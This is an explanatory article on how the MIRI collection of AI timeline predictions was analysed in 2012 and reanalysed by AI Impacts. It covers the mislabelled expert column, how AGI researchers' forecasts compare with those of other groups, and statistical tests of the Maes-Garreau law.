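# AI Impacts' reanalysis of the MIRI AI predictions dataset: which groups expected human-level AI sooner, and why

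## The MIRI collection of predictions and the 2012 paper that analysed it

The MIRI AI predictions dataset is a collection of public statements, the oldest from the 1950s, about when human-level AI will arrive. Human-level AI means a machine that matches humans across a broad range of cognitive abilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, commissioned the collection when it was still called the Singularity Institute. Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Kaj Sotala, of MIRI, analysed it in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). In 2015 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI led by Katja Grace, cleaned and recoded the data and compared the forecasts of different groups.

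Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a near-synonym for human-level AI, gave earlier dates than other AI researchers did. In this literature, "optimistic" forecasters are those who expect human-level AI sooner, whether or not they think it will be good. AI Impacts (2015) asked about the gap in a blog post titled "Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?" AGI researchers may know more, because they work on the problem and see progress that others miss. The gap could also come from selection bias, which arises here if people's opinions about AI timelines affect whether they join the field. People who already thought AGI was near had more reason to make it their career. If so, their early dates would reflect who joined the field more than what anyone learned there.

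Because of a misread spreadsheet column, the 2012 paper reported that experts and non-experts made forecasts that looked the same. That finding would suggest that experts had no special information to offer.

### What the collection holds

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and gathered the statements, and Sotala sorted them into categories, according to *ai timeline prediction data*, the post in which Armstrong released the spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala used "prediction" broadly, so the 257 predictions in the collection include conditional scenarios (if human-level AI is cheap to copy, mass unemployment follows), plans for building AI, and claims about the field as a whole, such as that AI needs a new understanding of epistemology first. Only 95 of the 257 gave a timeline for human-level AI, and the later disputes all concern those 95.

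Even the 95 predictions do not all describe the same event. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* gives an example from interviews in which researchers could explain their answers. Pei Wang took "roughly as good as humans" to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, whatever its behaviour. Nils Nilsson reinterpreted the question as when AI could do around 80 percent of human jobs at least as well as people do. It is unclear whether these two milestones would be reached at around the same time, and a table of dates does not show the difference between them.

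The statements also came in different forms. Some gave ranges, some gave a year with a probability, and some concerned machines slightly below or far above human ability. To compare them, Armstrong went through the list and reduced each one to a single year, which he called the median date:

- For a range he took the midpoint, rounded down, so that "between 2030 and 2045" would become 2037.
- For a year with a 50 percent likelihood he took that year.
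- For a survey or other collection of expert opinions he took the prediction of the median expert.
- For a forecast of partial AI or of superintelligence, with no other date, he took the date as it stood. The list had about as many of one as of the other, and few of either.

Phrases like "within thirty years" and "during this century" required a judgement call, since each could mean a range or an end-date. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that one person who expects AI "in about 100 years" and another who expects it "within about 100 years" probably hold similar views, yet their median dates could be 50 years apart. Armstrong published a second copy of the spreadsheet without his medians and encouraged readers to produce their own. He also noted that the list included his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he had counted as a non-expert prediction and no longer stood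 by.

### What the 2012 paper reported

Armstrong and Sotala had theoretical reasons to expect poor forecasts before they looked at any dates. Psychologists have found that expert judgement works best on repetitive tasks with prompt feedback, and people who forecast the arrival of AI get almost no feedback. Armstrong and Sotala found that only one of the task properties they list as favourable to experts clearly applied to AI forecasting, namely that people expect and tolerate some errors.

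The data seemed to bear them out. Gaps of fifty years between one expert's median date and another's were common. The authors then calculated how far ahead each forecast looked, from the year of the statement to the median date. Of 62 predictions that they labelled expert, 21 (34 percent) fell 16 to 25 years ahead. Of 33 that they labelled non-expert, 13 (39 percent) fell in the same window. The two graphs had almost the same shape, which they took as a strong hint that both groups reached their dates by similar psychological routes. One such route would be to choose a date near enough to make one's work relevant and far enough off that nobody can refute it during one's career. A graph of 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, most of them from before the slump in AI research of the 1980s and 1990s, looked much the same again. (The paper also tested, and rejected, the idea that people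 predict AI just before their own death.)

The 2012 paper compares these graphs by eye, without a statistical test, and the groups are small. For groups of 62 and 33, the usual 95 percent margin on a difference between two percentages is about 20 points either way. Shares of 34 and 39 percent are therefore compatible with no difference and also with a fairly large one. Even with correct labels, the comparison would only have failed to detect a difference, which is weaker than evidence that none exists.

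### The mislabelled column

The 2012 paper described its non-experts as journalists, writers and amateurs, and its experts as people with a background in AI research, software development or a similar field. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that the public spreadsheet does not divide people this way. It has eight columns for how each person arrived at a prediction: outside view, causal model, non-causal model, philosophical argument, expert authority, non-expert authority, restatement, and unclear. At some point between the coding and the analysis, "expert authority" was taken to mean that the person making the prediction was an expert.

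Grace concluded from the comments in the spreadsheet that the label applied both when an expert gives a date on intuition, without further justification, and when a non-expert relies on what experts think. For example, an AI professor's intuitive guess gets the label, and so does the prediction of a journalist who repeats it. If the professor instead extrapolates from trends in computing hardware, the prediction goes unlabelled, like those of amateurs who consulted nobody.

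Grace's evidence for the mistake is circumstantial but strong. The spreadsheet marks exactly 62 predictions as "expert authority" and leaves 33 unmarked, the same figures that the paper gives for experts and non-experts. No other column could plausibly have been used to separate the two groups. Sotala, who did the coding, also thought this must have been what happened.

The collection often includes several predictions by one person, and five people are classed as experts for some predictions and non-experts for others: Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec. This overlap tends to make the two groups' predictions more alike, but the repeat entries make up only a little over a tenth of the data, so they cannot account for all of the similarity. Other people were misclassified, if "expert" means someone who works or has worked in AI. Ben Goertzel, Marcus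 Hutter and Kevin Warwick, all AI researchers, counted as non-experts, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Brad Darrach counted as experts.

The paper had therefore compared two mixed groups. One combined experts who gave no reasons with non-experts who deferred to experts, and the other combined experts who gave reasons with most of the non-experts. Grace thought the similarity between these groups was real but probably uninteresting. Whether someone mentions reasons on a given occasion is close to chance, and Kurzweil, for example, gives about the same date whether or not he mentions hardware trends.

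It is harder to say how much this weakened the original claim. Grace counted only about ten obviously misplaced entries among the 95, though she considered another 30 dubious for other reasons. Mixing two groups shrinks any real difference between them, so experts and non-experts would have looked somewhat more alike than they were. But if most of the labels were roughly right, a very large difference should still have been partly visible. Grace judged the overlap too loose to support a conclusion about experts, which seems right. The correction removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference to forecasts, but it doesn't show that expertise matters.

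Grace's post did not rerun the comparison with proper labels. AI Impacts had called the finding doubtful in a June 2015 version of *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, and Grace held back the full explanation because she hoped to redo the analysis. She published it without the new analysis in May 2016 so that people would stop relying on the result. Instead, she offered AI Impacts' grouping of predictors into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else, and Armstrong contributed a short table using the same groups.

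Both authors accepted the correction. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that he had coded the data one way and that a miscommunication had led to a different reading. He credited the open data for the discovery. He also warned against concluding that AI experts are good forecasters after all, because they still disagree widely, many of their past predictions have proved false, and the psychology of expertise suggests that skill at this task should be very hard to acquire.

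Wide disagreement proves that many individual forecasts are wrong, but AI Impacts notes that the forecasts taken together could still be informative. The psychological argument concerns forecasting tasks in general, and AI Impacts had not looked closely at how large an effect it implies for AI. The comparison between experts and laypeople may also reveal little, because laypeople who get their dates from experts will resemble them however much the experts know. A commenter in the online discussion of *How We're Predicting AI* raised this when the paper came out, recalling that many of the non-experts had drawn on what experts were saying, though another participant did not remember the data that way.

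### The problem with counting failures

The mislabelled column does not affect the paper's argument from failed predictions. Armstrong and Sotala reasoned that if forecasts in general resemble those that have already failed, recent forecasts probably have the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that this comparison has its own selection bias, because a forecast counts as failed only after its date has passed, and forecasts with short horizons reach their dates first.

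AI Impacts illustrates this with an imaginary world in which, for thirty years, people have divided their forecasts among 10, 20 and 30 years ahead. Suppose that one person made a forecast of each length in 1980, in 1990 and in 2000. At the end of 2010, with no human-level AI in sight, the record looks like this:

| Year of forecast | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
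| 1980 | 1990: failed | 2000: failed | 2010: failed |
| 1990 | 2000: failed | 2010: failed | 2020: still open |
| 2000 | 2010: failed | 2020: still open | 2030: still open |

Forecasting habits never changed in this example, yet three of the six failed forecasts looked ten years ahead, two looked twenty and only one looked thirty. If people made new forecasts in 2010, those would have to be much shorter than the old ones for the whole collection to have the same mix as the failures. For example, six ten-year forecasts, three twenty-year forecasts and no thirty-year forecasts would produce that mix.

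So a match between the failures and the full set suggests that recent forecasters behave differently from earlier ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. The bias would disappear if the batches of forecasts were made a century apart, because the dates predicted in every old forecast would have passed before anyone made a new one. Forecasts in the MIRI collection typically look around twenty years ahead, and the typical time between forecasts is also around twenty years, so the bias is substantial.

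This would be mildly good news for recent forecasts, but a direct comparison points the other way. AI Impacts compared predictions from before 2000 with those from 2000 onwards and found similar distributions. The share of predictions that put AI within a given number of years never differed between the two groups by more than about 15 percentage points, a gap that chance could easily produce. If the older methods were bad, this similarity is some evidence against the newer ones. The two results do not fit together neatly, probably because 15 failed predictions are too few for anyone to notice by eye that long forecasts are missing from them.

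Similar forecasts in different decades need not be a sign of carelessness either. AI Impacts observes that some reasonable beliefs about when AI will arrive look the same after time has passed. For example, someone who thinks AI has a constant 3 percent chance of arriving in any given year will, until it arrives, always put the even-odds date about 23 years away. That is within the window that Armstrong and Sotala found suspicious.

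### Later citations

Encyclopedia coverage of AGI now includes the criticism of how the 2012 paper sorted its experts, but two research reports repeat the paper's finding without the correction. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a 2015 version of the paper for the claim that expert predictions contradict each other and are indistinguishable from those of non-experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND Corporation report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, quotes the same finding and extends it to past failed predictions. Both reports use the finding to urge caution about AI timelines, though the disagreement among forecasters would have been enough to support that caution. The claim about experts and non-experts rests on a comparison that never separated the two groups, as both of the paper's authors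 have agreed since 2016.

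## How AI Impacts recoded the data and what each group predicted

Comparing experts with outsiders requires deciding which statements to include, what date each one implies and what kind of person made it. AI Impacts (2015) made these decisions afresh and published its own version of the spreadsheet in May 2015. It kept editing the file afterwards, so its published counts may not match the current version exactly.

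### From 95 predictions to 65

AI Impacts started from the 95 dated predictions and ended with 65. It removed:

- summary results of large surveys, which the original list had counted as single predictions
- entries that seemed to repeat the same data from different sources
- repeat predictions by the same person less than ten years apart
- data that someone appeared to have collected in a biased way, where AI Impacts could not correct the bias
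- entries that did not seem to be about general AI

AI Impacts also fixed typos and added some predictions that the original search had missed, so it must have removed more than 30. The last sheet of the spreadsheet lists the deleted entries, most with an explanation, and anyone who disagrees can put them back.

The survey rule matters because one survey can contain more opinions than the rest of the list. The original list appears to have counted a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists as one prediction, though 27 percent of them expected human-level AI within 20 years and 42 percent expected it to take more than 50. The ten-year rule keeps frequent forecasters from being counted too many times. Luke Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes forecasts by the mathematician I. J. Good from 1959, 1962,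 1965 and 1970, and the rule allows at most two of those four.

Cleaning the data left the median of Armstrong's median dates at 2030 and moved the mean from 2040 to 2046. AI Impacts did not rerun the 2012 paper's tests on the shorter list, because most of that paper's findings were qualitative, such as judgments about whether two graphs show "a visible difference."

### Two dates in place of one

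Many statements about AI give only an earliest or a latest date for its arrival. For example, someone who says that AI will not exist by 2080 has not said when it will. AI Impacts therefore recorded up to two years for each statement. The minimum probable year (minPY) is the earliest year at which the statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not to exist. The maximum improbable year (maxIY) is the latest year at which it implies that human-level AI is less likely than not to exist. Few people spoke in these terms, so the coding was rough.

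The table applies both schemes to five statements, supposing that each speaker made them in 2010.

| Statement | Armstrong's median date | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will arrive in about 2045 | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| AI will not be here by 2080 | 2080, if any | none | 2080 |
| AI will obviously exist before 3000 | 3000 as an end-date, 2505 as a range | 3000 | none |
| AI will come within about 100 years | 2110 as an end-date, 2060 as a range | 2110 | none |
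| AI will come in about 100 years | 2110 | 2110 | 2110 |

The schemes agree about 2045 but make different errors on other statements. Armstrong had no rule for denials. He always chose either a date the person had given or the midpoint of a range, so he could only code the second statement as 2080, though the speaker may expect AI in 2300 or never. AI Impacts' coding gives the last two speakers the same minPY, 2110, which removes the possible 50-year gap between them. But it gives the third speaker a minPY of 3000, and someone who thinks AI will "obviously" exist by then probably expects it much sooner.

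Good's forecasts are a real example of this problem. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978, which gives a minPY of 1978 under AI Impacts' rules. In 1965 he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which gives a minPY of about 2000. Part of the 22-year jump probably comes from the wording, though Good may also have grown more cautious in between (by 1970 he was saying about 1994).

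The date also depends on what people are asked. If someone thinks AI will probably exist by 2020, but an interviewer asks only whether it will exist in 2060, they will say yes and their minPY will be 2060. So if the coder read the statement correctly, a person's true even-odds year can be earlier than their minPY but not later. It can be later than their maxIY but not earlier. AI Impacts therefore treats its graphs of minPY as an upper bound, with people's real even-odds dates somewhere to the left of the curve.

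This matters for the group comparison, which uses only minPY. A group whose members tend to talk about distant dates will look pessimistic regardless of what they believe.

Over the whole dataset the median minPY is 2037 and the median maxIY is 2033, a few years later than Armstrong's 2030. Both means are 2067, but a few extreme predictions dominate them. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, mentions a forecast from 2012 that gave the year 3012. In a set of 65, that entry alone would pull the mean about 15 years later. (The caption to the chart in her post swaps the meanings of minPY and maxIY.)

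### Sorting people into four groups

AI Impacts classed each person as an AGI researcher, other AI researcher, futurist or "other", based on their apparent research areas and activities. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, calls the procedure quick and imprecise. It relied on some web searches, but mostly on what "Paul" (presumably Paul Christiano, who published with Grace at AI Impacts) knew about the fields and the people. He did not think he had looked at the predicted dates before sorting, though he probably knew some of them already.

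Someone who knows the predicted dates can let them influence how they label the people who made the predictions. Grace suspected this happened with the futurists, because how confident people sounded about futuristic technology may have affected whether Paul labeled them futurists. If so, the futurists' early dates are partly a result of how AI Impacts chose the group. Similarly, if two AI researchers do the same work, the one who says human-level AI is close may sound more like an AGI researcher and be labeled as one.

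AI Impacts argued that its uses of the categories did not require much precision. That seems fair for the broad ordering of the groups but is less convincing for the exact medians, because the groups are so small that reclassifying two or three people could shift a median by years.

### Predictions from 2000 onwards

AI Impacts split the predictions at the year 2000. It chose that year as a natural cutoff for recent predictions, without consciously considering the data. The late predictions, those made from 2000 onwards, were as follows.

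| Group | Number of people | Median minPY |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 41 | 2042 |

The median AI researcher's date is 18 years later than the median AGI researcher's, but the gap is not the same throughout the two groups. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* orders each group's predictions from soonest to latest and compares those at the same relative position. The gap is about five years among the soonest predictions and at least about sixty among the latest. For almost any year this century, the share of AGI researchers who predicted AI by that year is at least 20 percentage points higher than the share of other AI researchers who did.

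So the most optimistic people in the two groups roughly agree, and the groups differ mainly on how late AI might be. The sixty-year figure is the least reliable, however, because only two or three people make up the latest fifth of each group, and minPY is most likely to overstate what someone believes when the date is very late.

Grace warns, based on the 18-year gap, that collections of "expert predictions" usually mix AGI researchers with other AI researchers, which could move the median by around two decades.

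The figure for outsiders is the least reliable of the four. AI Impacts gives their late median as 2101 when it compares the groups but 2062 when it compares public statements with surveys, and it does not explain the difference. With six people, the median falls between the third and fourth dates, which may be decades apart, so a small edit to the spreadsheet or a different way of choosing a value between those dates could change it greatly. The coding may also contribute, since a statement that AI will arrive "this century" would have a minPY of about 2100. The order of the groups is the same with either figure, but the gap between AI researchers and outsiders is 50 years with 2101 and 11 years with 2062.

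Futurists look about as optimistic as AGI researchers, and AI Impacts also gives their median as 2030. But there are only six of them, and Grace noted that it is sometimes hard to distinguish a futurist from someone who merely makes claims about the future.

### Differences in when people spoke

The predictions from before 2000 include none by AGI researchers, so they can't be used to test the main comparison. They show how a difference in when predictions were made can look like a difference in opinion. They come from seven AI researchers, eight futurists and three others, with median dates of 1988, 2031 and 2036 respectively. Taken at face value, these medians suggest that AI researchers were then 43 years more optimistic than futurists, and about 70 percent of the AI researchers gave a date earlier than any futurist did.

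Much of this gap arises because the AI researchers made their forecasts earlier. If two people both expect AI in 25 years, but one makes the forecast in 1963 and the other in 1998, their predicted dates are 35 years apart. Muehlhauser attributes five forecasts made before 1971 to the field's earliest scientists, while many of the futurists belonged to a circle that emerged in the 1990s. He found only three forecasts from between 1971 and 1992.

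Real optimism may also have played a part. All six predictions made before 1980 were for dates less than 30 years away, the median distance for the whole dataset. The probability of all six falling below the median by chance is one in 64, or 1.6 percent. Some of the best-known early forecasts are unreliable evidence of what researchers thought. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it.

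AI Impacts did not check whether timing also explains part of the gap since 2000. The late predictions span at least 12 years, and AGI researchers may have made theirs earlier on average. Early and late predictors looked about equally far ahead (the correlation between the year of a prediction and its distance ahead is only 0.13), so a group that made its predictions five years earlier should give dates about five years earlier. For timing to explain the whole 18-year gap, the AGI researchers would have had to make their predictions about 18 years before the others, but only 15 years separate 2000 from the publication of the dataset.

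AGI researchers and AI researchers also differed when they made their predictions at about the same time. In 2011 and 2012 the transhumanist Alexander Kruel asked a range of people more or less the same questions, and AI Impacts included their answers. The median prediction was 2031 among the AGI researchers he interviewed and 2062 among the AI researchers. Timing may still account for some of the 18 years, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

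### Whether chance could explain the gap

Armstrong's table, which Grace published in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, avoids the timing problem in another way, by counting the years from each prediction to its minPY. It gives the percentage of each group's predictions that fell 10 to 25 years ahead and the percentage that fell more than 75 years ahead. It doesn't give the counts, but they can be reconstructed from the percentages.

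| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Reconstructed counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 7 and 1 of 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 6 and 5 of 22 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 7 and 3 of 15 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 1 and 4 of 8 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 21 and 13 of 58 |

The reconstruction is probably right. Combined, the counts for the four groups give the percentages Armstrong reported for everyone, and each group's size differs by at most one from AI Impacts' total for early and late predictions combined. There were only 16 late AI researchers, so the row of 22 must include early ones.

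Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". He thought AGI researchers looked optimistic and much like futurists. He thought the others looked pessimistic and were the only group that didn't favour dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose that window, but the groups are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. It treats the 13 AGI researchers' predictions as a random draw from the 35 predictions by AGI and other AI researchers, 13 of which fall in the window. On average, about five of the drawn predictions would fall in the window. Seven or more, the number observed being seven, would do so in about 11 percent of draws. A two-sided test also counts results in the opposite direction that are no more likely than seven.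 Here that means two or fewer, which would occur in about 4 percent of draws. Adding the two probabilities gives a p-value of about 0.16.

If the two groups held the same views, a difference at least this unusual would appear by chance about one time in six. The usual threshold is less than one in twenty. But with so few people, the test could detect only large differences. If nine AGI researchers had chosen the window instead of seven, the p-value would have been about 0.03. For predictions more than 75 years ahead (1 of 13 against 5 of 22), the p-value is about 0.38.

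The share of predictions in a 10-to-25-year window is also an awkward measure of optimism, because it excludes people who expect AI in five years as well as those who expect it in fifty. The late dates allow a more direct test. Grace reports that about 85 percent of AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher, which is consistent with 11 of 13. If the groups did not differ, the probability of 11 or more falling on the early side would be 3 to 6 percent, depending on which of the two middle AI researchers is used as the median. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to between 6 and 12 percent. This is better evidence for a real gap than Armstrong's table, but it is borderline and does not adjust for timing.

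### Predictors who knew each other

Both calculations assume that each prediction is a separate piece of evidence. Muehlhauser gives reasons to doubt this, and his criticism applies directly, because the 65 forecasts he examined are AI Impacts' own dataset. He found that three clusters account for about 70 percent of them:

- 5 forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- 18 came from a fairly close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s and mostly met on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4.
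- 23 came from Kruel's interviews.

These add up to 46 of 65, or 71 percent. Muehlhauser gives the remainder as 29, but 65 minus 46 is 19, so 29 is presumably a mistake.

Some clusters weaken the comparison more than others. Kruel's interviewees could account for more than half of the 41 late predictions, so the results depend heavily on whom one interviewer approached. But the interviewees came from different circles. They included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the AI researchers Nils Nilsson and Shane Legg, and the historian Richard Carrier. Kruel also asked them similar questions, which makes their answers easier to compare.

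The 1990s futurists are more of a problem because they discussed the future of AI with each other for years, so their predicted dates may reflect a few shared arguments. AI Impacts sorted people by what they worked on, and may have counted some of these futurists as AGI researchers. If so, the 13 AGI researchers represent fewer than 13 independent opinions, and chance could explain the gap more easily than the calculations suggest.

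The search may have favoured these circles. MIRI, which commissioned the list, also created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the 1990s futurists. Muehlhauser came across other forecasts that qualified for the collection but were not in it, and he thought searchers with different contacts, for example in machine learning, might have found a fairly different set.

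## Do people predict AI just before their own death?

Some people who expect human-level AI soon also hope it will save them from dying. The Maes-Garreau law is the idea that this hope leads people to predict AI just before their own death. If it did, the predicted dates would partly reflect the forecasters' ages, and an older group would look more optimistic than a younger one. Armstrong, Sotala and AI Impacts all tested this idea on the MIRI collection.

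### Where the law came from

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to upload their minds into computers. They thought someone could convince the first superhuman AI to develop the technology immediately, so they only had to stay alive until then. In 1993 Maes gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Her colleague Rodney Brooks later wrote in a book that she had found as many public predictions of uploading as she could and compared the predicted dates with the years the predictors would turn seventy. According to Brooks, the two matched for each person. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check this.

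The journalist Joel Garreau noticed the same hope and extended the idea to other technologies. He suggested that once a technology seems achievable, people tend to expect it within their lifetimes. In 2007, Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, turned the two observations into a law in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*. He defined the "point" as the latest date a prediction could come true while the person who made it was still alive. His law is that most favorable predictions about future technology fall no later than that date.

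Under Kelly's law, the weak form, people predict that a hoped-for technology will arrive within their own lifetime. Maes reported a stronger form, in which they predict it will arrive near the end of their lifetime. A thirty-year-old who expects AI in ten years fits the weak form but not the strong one.

The early evidence for both is thin. Kelly and a researcher collected predictions of the singularity, the moment when superhuman AI makes the future impossible to imagine, along with the predictors' birthdates. Half of the predictions fell within the predictor's lifetime, but only if everyone lives to 100. Maes's result is more striking, but it could be a coincidence if the predictors were of similar age and shared a forecast. Kelly himself notes the coincidence that most baby boomers should be dead by 2040, which was also the average predicted date for the singularity. A boomer who simply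 repeated that date would seem to have chosen a date near their own death.

### Comparing predictions with lifespans

Sotala tested the weak form when the MIRI data first came out. He assumed that everyone lives to 80 and checked whether each predicted date came before the predictor's death. It did for 31 of 65 predictions (48 percent). When he counted only each person's first prediction, the figure was 19 of 46 (41 percent). Neither share is a majority, but the samples are too small to rule out a slim majority.

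Both shares are probably a little low. Sotala included predictions from people whose age he did not know if the predicted date was so late that they would obviously be dead by then. He did not include very early predictions from people of unknown age, so the extra cases all counted against the Maes-Garreau law.

The assumed lifespan matters more. Sotala also listed the gap between the predicted date of AI and the predictor's expected death for 37 people, with one prediction each. The results are very different when his list is recounted with the lifespan that Maes, Sotala or Kelly each assumed.

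| Assumed lifespan | Predictions within the person's lifetime |
|---|---|
| 70 (Maes) | 11 of 37 (30%) |
| 80 (Sotala) | 18 of 37 (49%) |
| 100 (Kelly) | about 27 of 37 (73%) |

Even if a large majority predicted AI within their lifetimes, that would not show they were thinking about their own deaths. A forty-year-old who expects to live to 80 has 40 years left, and the median prediction in AI Impacts' version of the dataset is 30 years ahead, so most forty-year-olds would fit the weak form by giving an ordinary forecast. A better test would be to shuffle the ages among the predictions many times and count how often the predicted dates fall within a lifetime. Sotala judged only by eye and thought the data looked roughly as they would if age and predicted date were unrelated. He also found that younger people were more likely to predict AI within their lifetimes, which would be expected if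 age has no influence on forecasts, because younger people have more years left.

The strong form is easier to test because it implies that predicted dates should cluster around the predictor's expected death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22 percent) fell within five years before or after the expected death. An earlier version of the analysis, based on the list of 37, found 6 (16 percent). The strong form therefore doesn't describe what most people do.

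Sotala's list provides a rough comparison for how many dates would fall near death by chance, which these counts do not show. The dates do not peak at death: six of the 37 fall in the eleven-year window centred on expected death, seven in the eleven years before that window and four in the eleven years after it. If the target is Maes's age of seventy instead, eight dates fall within five years of it, but with so few people, two more dates mean little.

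The median date in the list is two years after the person's expected death, which superficially resembles the law. But a fifty-year-old who gives the typical forecast of 30 years will name the year they turn 80. This could explain Armstrong's observation that fifty-year-olds might be slightly more likely to predict AI just within their lifetimes. The middle half of the dates also ranges widely, from 10 years before expected death to 30 years after it.

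### The correlation with age

AI Impacts tested the Maes-Garreau law without assuming a lifespan. If people predict that AI will arrive just before their own deaths, older people should expect it in fewer years than younger people do, so age and years to AI should be negatively correlated. AI Impacts found a correlation of -0.017 in its cleaned dataset. This is negative, as the law implies, but so weak that age accounts for only about 0.03 percent of the variation in years to AI. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes that the law probably does not hold for human-level AI, or that it is very weak or hidden by some other effect. For example, older researchers may have seen more forecasts fail and become more cautious, which would offset a tendency to predict AI before their deaths.

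This result provides little evidence for or against the weak form. If a thirty-year-old, a forty-five-year-old and a sixty-year-old all expect AI in 15 years, their forecasts don't vary with age, yet all three expect to live to see it.

Whether it counts against the strong form depends on how large a correlation the strong form would produce. Suppose that everyone expects to live to 80 and predicts AI for that year, give or take some scatter that has nothing to do with age:

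years to AI = (80 − age) + scatter

Each extra year of age then takes one year off the forecast, so the covariance between age and years to AI is minus the variance of age. The variance of years to AI is the variance of age plus the variance of the scatter. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the expected correlation:

correlation = −(spread of ages) / √(spread of ages² + scatter²)

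Here "spread" and "scatter" are both standard deviations. With no scatter the correlation would be -1, and it shrinks towards zero as the scatter grows. The table assumes a spread of 12 years in the predictors' ages. The last column shows how many people a study would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting the correlation.

| Scatter | Expected correlation | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | -0.37 | about 55 |
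| 45 years | -0.26 | about 115 |
| 100 years | -0.12 | about 550 |

Suppose AI Impacts knew the ages of 50 predictors. The 95 percent confidence interval around the correlation of -0.017 would run from about -0.29 to 0.26, which would rule out the first row of the table but not the other two.

The scatter was probably at least as large as in the second row. In Sotala's list of 37, the gaps between predicted date and expected death have a standard deviation of about 45 years. AI Impacts' dataset may be more scattered, since it seems to include the 2012 forecast of AI in 3012. That one entry would raise the scatter in a group of 50 to around 130 years. Survey answers also vary widely. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of experts for the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of AI that could do most human jobs. The standard deviation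 was 153 years across all 170 respondents, and between 110 and 200 years within the groups.

A few very distant dates cause much of this scatter. Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year up to 5000, and their respondents' median forecast was 2040, while the mean was 2081. A test that used only the rank order of ages and forecasts would limit the effect of extreme dates and be more likely to find a real relationship.

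If a century of scatter in the predictions did hide the strong form of the bias, few people would be predicting AI near their own deaths, but the bias could still matter, because a sixty-year-old would on average predict AI 20 years earlier than a forty-year-old. This could explain the whole 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers only if the AGI researchers were about 18 years older on average, which seems unlikely.

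### Wishful thinking

AI Impacts treats the law as an easily checked example of a broader concern, that people's hopes influence when they expect AI. Strong wishful thinking would make forecasts less accurate, because what people want has no bearing on when AI will arrive. AI Impacts therefore takes the law's apparent failure as evidence that wishful thinking does not strongly influence forecasts.

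This is reasonable, but the evidence is weak. The correlation could easily miss a real effect, and it could only detect wishful thinking that varies with age. If everyone who hoped for AI took 15 years off their honest estimate, their forecasts would be much too early, but this would not create any correlation with age.

A positive result would also have been ambiguous, because it could have a cause other than hope. In The Technium, Kelly suggested that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own deaths, so they tend to picture futures within their lifetimes. This could produce the same pattern in people who have no wish to see the technology, or who dread it.

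AI Impacts qualifies its conclusion by noting that the law could hold for the predictions that Maes and Kelly collected but fail for the MIRI collection. If the law arises because people want to believe they will avoid death, it should apply most strongly to technologies that could save them. Uploading and the singularity could do so fairly directly, but human-level AI does not seem to.

That distinction is less clear for people who expect the singularity to follow soon after human-level AI, as Maes's colleagues did. Some of the futurists in the dataset may have thought the same, so they would be the natural group to test. But AI Impacts counted only 14 futurists. With a group that small, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about 0.5 in either direction, so a test could miss even a fairly strong effect.

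As a more direct test, AI Impacts suggested checking whether people who expect human-level AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) in effect ran this test on 289 machine learning researchers, surveyed mainly in late 2019. Respondents gave probabilities for five long-run outcomes, from "extremely bad" (scored -2) to "extremely good" (scored 2), which the authors combined into an average score. They checked whether this score and other characteristics predicted how many years away respondents put human-level AI. They used the logarithm of the years, which reduces the influence of very distant dates.

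Expecting a better outcome made almost no difference. Each additional point on the scale was associated with a timeline about 3 percent shorter, and the 95 percent interval ran from about 24 percent shorter to 24 percent longer. Researchers who had finished their first degree longer ago, and so were probably older, also gave slightly shorter timelines, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The wording of the question had a clearer effect, with researchers giving earlier dates when asked for the year by which AI would reach a given probability than when asked for the probability of AI by a given year.

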